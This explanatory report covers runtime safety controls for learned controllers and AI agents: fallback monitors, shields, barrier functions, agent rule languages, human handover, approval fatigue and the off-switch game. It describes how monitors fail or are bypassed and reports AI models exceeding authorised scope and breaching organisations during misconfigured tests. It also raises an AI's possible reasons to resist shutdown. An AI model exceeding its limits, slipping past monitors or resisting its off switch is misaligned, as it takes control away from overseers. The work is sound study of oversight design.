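The calendar code can enforce the clinic's fourth bound because every booking has to pass through it. Most actions pass through a similar point before they take effect, such as a calendar key, a payment service or the wiring of a motor. A program placed there can refuse or replace an action without needing an explanation of why the model chose it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it has the authority to carry them out only while a separate mechanism finds that certain conditions are met. Engineers developed the idea for machines that move, where they can sometimes prove that it works. Those proofs apply only partly to agents that make bookings and payments.

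### Fallback controllers

The standard design is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A fallback controller can do much less, often only stop the machine, but it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first wanted the design so they could try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software while it ran. Lui Sha set it out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw's dissertation (2008) describes Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

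Sorting a list is a simple example of this approach. A fast, unproven routine sorts the list, a short check confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items, and a slow, proven routine takes over if the check fails. The final list is correct regardless of who wrote the fast routine. Sorting is an easy case because a badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it, and the program can start again from the original. A car can't undo its movements, so its monitor has to act before anything goes wrong.

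Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall, and the fallback can only brake. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after the monitor's decision and then slow the car at 5 m/s². From a speed v, the car needs a distance of

d = 0.5v + v² / (2 × 5).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 m. At 25 m/s it is 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 m, so a 25% increase in speed adds 50% to the distance. A monitor that always switches 50 m from the wall would stop the slower car in time, but the faster one would still hit the wall at nearly 16 m/s. The switching rule therefore has to depend on both speed and distance. It also needs a margin for the time between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between checks, so the threshold has to be 52 m.

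*Certified Control* (2021) gives the general form of this rule. The designer defines a safe region, which excludes collisions and other bad outcomes, and a smaller recovery region, from which the fallback can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the car is still in the recovery region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on this family of methods, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop from crashing.

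The tutorial opens with a real rescue from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system, which the air force had fitted less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was a human, but the design is the same for any other unverified controller.

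The safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback alone. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore needn't repeat the verification when the main controller changes. The clinic benefits in the same way when its supplier updates the model, because the calendar code still rejects a slot on day 91.

Engineers still have to verify the fallback, which can be hard for anything more complicated than braking. They can check it at run time instead of proving it safe in advance. The monitor repeatedly simulates the fallback from the current state, and lets the main controller continue only while the simulated fallback stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that these run-time checks can replace advance proof of the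 fallback. In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

The monitor also needs a rule for switching back from the fallback to the main controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lets the main controller resume once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor returns control as soon as the car re-enters the recovery region, the learned controller may accelerate toward the wall again, and the two controllers could keep alternating until the car reaches it. In the alternative, which Hobbs and colleagues call a latched system, the fallback keeps control until a stated release condition is met.

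### Shields

Reinforcement learning makes the problem harder because a learner improves by trying actions, some of which may be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield permits an action only if safety can still be maintained afterwards, whatever the environment does next.

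The shield is computed in advance from a written safety rule and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. The computation treats the system and its surroundings as players in a game, which the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The surroundings make the worst move the model allows, and the system responds. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the system can always avoid losing. The shield permits an action if it leads to a state in that set and forbids it otherwise.

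Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it can therefore add as much as 6 litres before it can be closed again. From 93 litres this gives at most 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. Between these limits the shield does not restrict the learner, which can, for example, look for the cheapest way to heat the water. Even this small problem produced a game with 602 states.

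A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the learner replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. The second arrangement also works for a model that nobody intends to retrain. But if the learner is credited with the reward for the replacement action during training, it has no incentive to stop choosing the unsafe one, and Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield must stay on after training. A model's clean record with a shield is not evidence that it would act safely without one.

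In some settings every action carries a little risk, so a shield that blocked all risk would block every action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore presents software that lets the user set a limit on acceptable risk, and demonstrates it on a simulated grid where the agent can slip into lava. The software builds a model of the environment automatically, so the user never has to write or read it. This is convenient in a simulation, where the program defines the whole environment, but for a real water tank someone has to measure how fast the water can flow.

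### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind chooses from a list of actions, whereas a car can brake by any amount. A control barrier function limits such continuous actions by degrees. The designer writes a function h of the system's state x that measures the remaining margin, so that the safe set consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. Every action must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. When h reaches zero it may not shrink at all, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, allow a more general function of h on the right-hand side and prove that, for reasonable safe sets, a controller can keep the system inside only if such a condition can be met.

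For the car, a suitable h is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/10, leaving out the half-second delay to keep the sums short. If a is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − va/5. With v = 20 m/s and γ = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ (0.5h − 20)/4:

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | up to +5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | none; the car may hold its speed |
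| 60 m | 20 m | must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 10 m | must brake at 3.75 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | must brake at the full 5 m/s² |

A Simplex monitor would do nothing at first and then brake fully, whereas the barrier function starts restricting the learned controller early and gently. At each moment, the software picks the permitted action closest to the one the controller requests. At 50 m, if the controller requests braking at 2 m/s², the software raises it to 3.75 m/s², but it leaves a request for 4.5 m/s² unchanged. A larger γ makes the intervention later and harsher.

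Ames and colleagues stress a second benefit, that the condition brings the system back if noise or an error in the model pushes it slightly outside the safe set. There, h is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so the margin must grow until the system is back inside. This requires actuators with spare capacity, and the car has none. Once the car is closer to the wall than its braking distance, full braking only stops h from falling further, and the car hits the wall.

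The hard part is finding h. For a car approaching a wall, h can be written in one line, but Hobbs and colleagues note that computing such safe sets in advance may become intractable for complicated systems. Nobody has a formula for how close an email agent is to making a serious mistake.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

While the methods above all check the proposed action, abstention checks the input, and the system declines to act if the input is too unlike the cases it was built and tested on. A program can measure this by comparing the model's internal numbers for a new message with those for known messages, or it can use the probability the model gives its own answer. That probability is easier to get but less reliable, since a model can give a wrong answer a high probability because the question is unlike those it was built and tested on. Either way, the owner sets a threshold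 on the score, as with an output classifier.

Invented figures for the clinic show the trade-off. Of 1,000 booking messages, 900 are familiar, and the assistant mishandles 1% of them. The other 100 are unusual, and it mishandles 30% of those. A loose threshold sends 60 unusual and 20 familiar messages to the receptionist, while a strict one sends 95 unusual and 150 familiar messages.

| Threshold | Messages for the receptionist | Mishandled by the assistant | Share of its messages mishandled |
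|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39 | 3.9% |
| Loose | 80 | 21 | 2.3% |
| Strict | 245 | 9 | 1.2% |

The first 80 handovers prevent 18 mistakes, or one for every four or five messages handed over. The next 165 prevent only 12, or one for about every 14. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because most of the remaining mistakes involve ordinary messages, which no measure of strangeness would flag.

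Abstention also works only when doing nothing is safe. A booking assistant can leave a message for the morning, but a model driving a car at 25 m/s can't just stop driving, so abstaining has to mean handing over to a fallback with 75 m of clear road ahead.

### Permissions, isolation and rules for software agents

The simplest control on a software agent is a permission list of the tools and data it may use. The clinic's fifth bound forbids the assistant to open medical records. If the IT firm issues a calendar key without access to those records, the bound holds whatever the model outputs. But permissions are coarse, and a key that can cancel one appointment can usually cancel all of them.

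An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a separate computer (or a walled-off part of one) that has its own files and no connections to anything else, or only a few chosen ones. It suits agents that write and run programs, because nobody can list in advance everything a program might do. Complete isolation would make the clinic's assistant useless, since it has to reach the real calendar, and each such connection needs its own rules.

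*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. For the clinic, the trigger could be any new calendar entry, the condition a date more than 90 days away, and the response to stop. A rule can also carry out a prepared action or have the model re-examine its plan. Re-examination guarantees nothing, because it leaves the decision to the model.

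The researchers tested the rules on a simulated household robot, an agent that runs code, and a self-driving system. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight traffic scenarios when the rules were applied. The code agent tried to run 422 programs in response to 750 risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories they flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw; excluding those categories, they flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, so about one in six flags was a false alarm. Checking a rule's conditions took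 under 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds, but rules that refer a decision to a person also add the time that person takes to respond.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks that appear in the tests. The zeros therefore show that the language can express known hazards and that the enforcement works. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did worse on cases it had not seen, catching 87% of the risky code and preventing five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.6%, so few of the blocks were mistaken, and a recall of 71%, so the rules missed nearly three in ten dangerous cases. They also describe 95.6% as the share of risky cases caught, which can't be right if the recall figure is correct. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering houseplants.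 Another stopped the car abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. With the brakes in the worked example, the car can stop in that distance only at 5 m/s or less, about the speed of a bicycle.

Rules of this kind check one action at a time, and a series of permitted actions can still end badly. Suppose a patient asks the assistant to move her appointment to a date four months away. It cancels the old slot, which is allowed, then requests the new one, which the calendar rejects as too far ahead. The patient is left without an appointment even though the assistant stayed within every bound. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a gap between the safety of actions and the safety of tasks, and finds no system that closes it reliably at scale. In Simplex terms, the agent left the recovery region when it cancelled, and the monitor flagged nothing until afterwards.

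*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each pending action against the whole record of the run so far, so it can enforce rules such as "validate every intermediate result before another tool uses it". On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. In 216 runs of tools already offered by companies such as NVIDIA, it found 34 confirmed violations. *ProbGuard* (2025) intervenes earlier, using an agent's behaviour so far to estimate how likely a violation is, but such an estimate gives a weaker guarantee than a rule.

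*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the stranded agent. The agent must first write a plan, and a proof tool checks every path through it before the agent acts. For an airline, the tool would reject a plan that cancels a ticket without first confirming that the passenger hasn't flown. A monitor then checks each action during the run, and if it blocks one, the plan shows what the agent can still do. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria followed its rules 100% of the time, against at most 93% for earlier methods, and completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as the best of them. The gain in completed tasks is more informative than the perfect compliance, which is almost guaranteed when the monitor enforces the same rules that define compliance. Whether those rules capture the airline's policy depends on the people who checked the machine-drafted versions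 by hand, clause by clause.

It is less clear whether simpler checks help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions can raise task success, because it prevents silent damage the agent could not have recovered from. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured similar checks on a customer-service benchmark and found no significant effect, possibly because checks have little to block when the model rarely attempts a forbidden action. In that case the checks still set a firm limit, but the owner should not expect them to improve service.

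### What the guarantees assume

All of these controls depend on their sensors. If the car's instrument overstates the distance by 5 m, a monitor set to switch at 50 m switches when the car is actually 45 m away, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s even though each component works as designed. A backup that reads the same faulty camera offers little protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that learned components share, which is one reason to build the fallback on a different method or sensor. For software agents, the sensor is the log. Li and colleagues assume that the log is complete, and VIGIL can't detect what happens inside a script that the agent starts. Checks in the operating system can detect some of this activity. *ActPlane* (2026) used them to handle 86 of 114 violations correctly, against 27 to 44 for checks at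 the level of the agent's tools. It still missed about a quarter, and the test left out rules about meaning, which an operating system can't check.

They also depend on a correct description of the hazard. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car needs 60 m to stop, so the monitor's 50 m threshold is too short. The water-tank shield has a worse problem. Alshiekh and colleagues designed it to work only while the tank behaves as modelled, and they count any departure from the model as a win for the system. So if a pipe bursts and the level falls faster than the model allows, the shield permits every action. An owner would want an alarm at that point, and would have to add it.

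Limits on what a model does also assume correct configuration, and that assumption failed publicly in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In August, Meta also reported a misconfiguration, this one made by a partner. Even a well-designed limit gives no protection if it is set up incorrectly, and the people who rely on it may not find out until an agent has gone past it.

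According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI decided in September to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model's own restraint matters even when outer limits are in place. A good enough limit would in theory make that restraint unnecessary, since the guarantee holds for any main controller, but OpenAI would not be configuring the limits at each customer's site, and a model that often tries to exceed its limits will eventually encounter one that someone has set up badly. Hobbs and colleagues, who trust outer limits more than most, also say that these should supplement some confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

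At the clinic, this failure could be as ordinary as the IT firm giving the assistant an administrator's key to fix a calendar fault and forgetting to take it back. The code that checks bookings would still be correct, but the assistant could bypass it.

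## Handing control to a person

Many systems use a person as the fallback. A clinic might send conversations about tablets to its receptionist, and a car that reaches the limits of its automation asks the driver to steer. This person has the authority and the controls to take over, but may have too little time to act, may not know what the system has just done, or may have stopped watching it.

### The steps of a handover

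ISO/IEC define a transfer of control as a change in who performs control over a system. The new controller takes over a set of control points (engagement), and the old one releases them (disengagement). Engagement can include a confirmation that the transfer has happened. According to a note to the definition, a transfer does not entail applying any control, so a receptionist can take over a conversation without yet doing anything for the patient.

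Suppose a patient writes to the clinic's assistant that she has swallowed twelve tablets. The website sends her the doctor's fixed message with the emergency number and sounds a tone at the front desk (request). The receptionist presses the handover button (engagement), and her name appears on the conversation for both her and the patient (confirmation). The assistant stops replying only after her name appears (disengagement).

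The assistant should stop replying only when the receptionist takes over. If it stopped at the request, while she was still on the phone, nobody would answer the patient. If it kept going after she had engaged, the patient could get two different answers. The IT firm should therefore build the handover as what ISO/IEC's vocabulary calls an "atomic operation", which is guaranteed either to happen completely or not to happen. The handover also needs a time limit. If nobody confirms within a minute, say, the software should ring a doctor.

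ISO/IEC warn of uncertainty on both sides of a transfer of control. The receptionist doesn't know what the assistant has already told the patient, or whether it has just cancelled her Thursday appointment. A short list of the assistant's last actions at the top of the screen would remove most of the receptionist's uncertainty. The software's uncertainty is harder to remove, because a button press doesn't prove that the receptionist has taken over, and she may have only wanted to stop the noise.

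Every handover also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define to include time, other resources and any side effects. In the clinic, the receptionist puts a caller on hold, and another patient may take the free slot in the meantime. ISO/IEC say transfers should stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. A minute or two is perhaps reasonable in a clinic, but it is too long for a car on a motorway, which covers nearly two kilometres in a minute.

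### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured handovers most thoroughly in partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies that measured how quickly drivers took control after a critical event or a request from the car. All the studies involved automation of at least level 2 on the industry's scale. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. One of the paper's three analyses of the average times compared conditions within the same study, so that differences between laboratories could not distort the comparison.

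The three analyses agreed on which factors were associated with faster takeovers. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers were faster on average when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or looking at another task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a light or no signal. They were also faster if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

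The averages don't show the slowest drivers, who matter most. In their slides on the same work, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 90 m during a 3-second takeover and 240 m during an 8-second one. As an invented example, suppose takeovers average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases and is a common shape for reaction times.

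| Drivers | Takeover time | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 s | 90 m |
| Slowest 1 in 20 | at least 5.8 s | at least 175 m |
| Slowest 1 in 100 | at least 8 s | at least 240 m |
| Slowest 1 in 1,000 | at least 11.6 s | about 350 m or more |

Braking adds another 90 m to each of these distances, with the brakes of the earlier example. If the car signals the driver to take over 200 m before a stationary lorry, a driver who takes over in the average time stops with 20 m to spare, but about one driver in four hits the lorry. To reduce that to one in a hundred, the car has to signal 330 m ahead, so its sensors must be able to detect the problem from that distance.

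Zhang and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow the average driver also make the times vary more. If holding a phone raised the mean from 3 to 4 seconds and the standard deviation grew in proportion, the slowest 1 in 100 drivers would go from 8 seconds to nearly 11. The average driver would need 30 m more road, and the slowest drivers would need 80 m more.

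Drivers react faster when the situation is urgent, so some of the slow ones could probably have taken over sooner but saw no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues ask for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. This is a real objection to designing for the slowest times, but a designer can't rely on a driver's sense of urgency, because a driver who is looking at her phone doesn't know that there is a lorry ahead. The effect of practice also suggests that some published averages are too optimistic, because a commuter who gets one takeover request a year gets almost no practice. Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis covered the time of the takeover and not its quality. A good takeover time can therefore include a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane.

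This assumes that the driver is at least waiting for a request to take over. Missy Cummings, who researches how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that once a car does the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do, and many drivers rely on the system too much and "check out". She said their eyes can be on the road while they are "a million miles away". If so, a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't establish whether the driver is ready to take over.

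### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adapts to traffic. It is a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it constantly and may have to notice a problem without a prompt from the car. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). When NHTSA closed the case, it judged that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

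In December 2023 Tesla recalled all the affected cars, about two million, and conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy. Tesla made the warnings larger and moved them higher on the screen in two models. It increased the monitoring of drivers just after they switch Autopilot on, and made the attention checks stricter when a car off the highway approaches traffic lights or similar controls. Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a way to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the lever instead of two.

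The single-pull setting addresses a handover that went wrong. A driver who accidentally nudged the wheel could cancel the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, leaving the car holding its speed with nobody steering it. In ISO/IEC's terms, the car had released one control point and kept another, without confirming that the driver had taken over the first. With the single-pull setting, the same nudge cancels both functions and the car slows markedly, which signals to the driver that she has to drive.

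In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the remedy worked. It had counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine the car struck something in its path, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override, the confusion that the single-pull setting was meant to prevent. Tesla had not made that setting the default on cars already on the road when they received the update. NHTSA notes that owners have to find it in a menu, that they can readily switch it off, and that its own testers could change it while driving. The testers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

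Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the remedy failed, since nobody outside Tesla knew how far those cars had driven with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage with and without the update, and for the number of cars each week with the single-pull setting on and off. Those figures would come close to showing whether the remedy worked. The recall statistics can't show this. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) as remedied, but that count presumably includes cars whose owners have never opened the menu.

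In August 2024 NHTSA gave Tesla an extra week to send some attachments, but the inquiry does not appear to have produced a public finding on the remedy by early October 2026. In September 2026, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards against drivers who wear sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera. The videos show that some drivers get past the monitoring altogether, though not how common this is.

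### People who approve a model's actions

Someone who reviews a model's recommendations usually has more time than a driver, and attention becomes the main problem. People tend to stop checking an aid that is mostly right, which psychologists call automation bias. They follow bad advice and overlook problems the aid failed to flag. Expertise helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong, from a supposed AI system. Even very experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the suggestion was wrong.

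Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. It is more telling that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but users evidently read the plans.

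To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was highest early in a session, at about 17%, and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that judged the same 1,053 commands blocked 937 (89%).

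Putting a person behind the classifier to catch the commands it missed would have helped only slightly, and somebody would have had to answer every request. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, leaving 110. If the testers had been as likely to notice these commands as the others (13.6%), they would have stopped about 16.

Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default for most subscribers, and it used this study to defend that decision. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. A programmer protecting her company's database might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment, and whether people tolerate the classifier depends on that number. Even so, other testers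 would have to do several times better for case-by-case approval to look like a strong control. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the software returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Many users had already turned off at least some permission requests. They started the agent with permission checks switched off in a quarter of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some point done that or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

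The clinic faces the same choice. A doctor could approve every reply before it goes out, but at ten seconds each, 10,000 replies a month would take her almost 28 hours. If ten of them contained dose advice and she caught breaches at the testers' rate of 13.6%, she would stop one or two. She could instead read only the 109 or so replies that the output classifier in the earlier example had blocked, which would take about 18 minutes. One in twelve of those replies contains a breach, so she has some reason to stay alert. Nobody has measured how well doctors do this job, so their catch rate may differ from the testers', but that would not change the difference in reading time.

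### Laws that require an overseer

Many laws nevertheless rely on a person to keep an automated decision within bounds. Ben Green criticizes this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, for reasons like those above. He also argues that the requirement itself does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system, assign a clerk to oversee it, and blame the clerk when something goes wrong. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

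The best reply is that most of this evidence concerns one badly designed job, checking a long stream of mostly correct outputs. People do other jobs around a model much better. They can hear an appeal from someone whose benefit an algorithm has stopped, notice that complaints have doubled within days, or decide to switch the model off. Nobody can list every failure in advance, and without a legal duty many organisations would remove the human reviewer to save a salary and add no other safeguard.

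That reply justifies keeping people involved, but it does not justify a rule that merely requires a person to be there. Green's demand for evidence also still applies. An agency that says its clerks catch the errors can test this by planting some errors and counting how many the clerks catch, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands. The reply is weakest where harm is immediate, because an appeal cannot help a driver who is already 90 m closer to the lorry.

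Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes something from both sides. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and it requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
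- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

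Besides requiring human oversight, Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts duties on the designer and names the powers the overseer needs. Its weakest item concerns awareness of automation bias. People can be aware of a bias and still not resist it, and a maker could probably satisfy this item with a paragraph in the manual. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, which would presumably be Green's first objection.

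These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle law. The clinic's assistant is probably not high-risk as long as it only books appointments, but it probably would be if the doctors let it decide which emergency patients to see first.

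## Stopping, rolling back and repairing a model

When a model has broken a bound, its owner can halt the system, restrict what it may do, roll it back to an earlier version, or repair the model itself. The stop button in Article 14 is the fastest of these remedies, but the faster remedies are also cruder. Halting the clinic's assistant takes seconds but stops every online booking. A successful repair would remove only the dose advice, though it might take the supplier months. Owners therefore often use a quick remedy to limit the damage while they prepare a slower one.

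Nobody can improvise these remedies in the middle of an incident. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Time | At the clinic | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Seconds | The website shows only telephone numbers | A switch outside the model, someone on duty who may use it without asking, and a tested way to finish or undo work in progress |
| Restrict | Minutes to hours | The IT firm withdraws the calendar key, or the manager tightens the system prompt | Separate keys for separate powers, and a reduced mode that staff have already tried |
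| Roll back | Hours to days | The supplier restores last month's model | A stored copy of the old version, computers to run it, a contract that allows it, and data that it can still read |
| Repair | Days to months | The supplier changes the weights | Examples of the failure, access to the weights, and tests of everything the model should still do |

A rollback can easily be incomplete. If the manager rewrote the system prompt to suit the new model, restoring only the old model pairs it with a prompt that nobody has tested it with. The clinic needs a record of which model, prompt and reply check ran together, and has to restore all three.

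### When switching off is unsafe

Switching a system off often does not put it in a safe state, as ISO/IEC defines the term. If someone cuts the power to the computer steering a car at 30 m/s on a motorway, and the car is pointing one degree away from the line of its lane, it drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it leaves the lane in under two seconds.

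If a self-driving car responds to a stop command by braking in its motorway lane, six seconds later it is stationary and the drivers behind have to avoid it. To stop safely, the car has to signal, change lanes and reach the hard shoulder, which takes working sensors and perhaps half a minute of driving. The stop command therefore has to start a manoeuvre under a fallback controller with its own power supply, instead of shutting everything down at once.

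Stopping a software agent partway through a task can leave data half converted. Suppose a clinic's IT firm tells a programming agent to split the full names of 6,000 patients into first names and surnames. After 2,500 records, someone notices that the agent is mangling double surnames and stops it. The old booking program expects one name field and the new one expects two, so neither can read all the records.

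The standard protection against this in a database is a transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the whole job had run in one transaction, stopping at record 2,500 would have left the database unchanged. But a transaction can't undo actions outside the database. If the agent had already emailed 2,500 patients to confirm their new spelling, someone would have to write to them all again.

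Most systems that take actions need two ways to stop. In an orderly stop, the system accepts no new work and finishes or undoes its current step, which suits an assistant halfway through moving an appointment. An emergency stop cuts the system off immediately, which suits an agent that is deleting records. The designer should decide in advance which stop each task needs, because someone using the system, such as a receptionist on the phone with a worried patient, can't work it out in the moment.

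### The off-switch game

Stopping a system also assumes that it won't interfere with its off switch. Some people have argued that a machine has no reason to resist being turned off unless somebody programs it to want to survive. Others reply that almost any goal gives it a reason, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a small mathematical model of this question in *The Off-Switch Game*.

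A robot can take an action that has value U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's objective is to maximize value for the human. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which has value 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Without asking, the robot can get the better of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. A faultless human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. In every possible case max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so

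E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human prevents the loss of 20.

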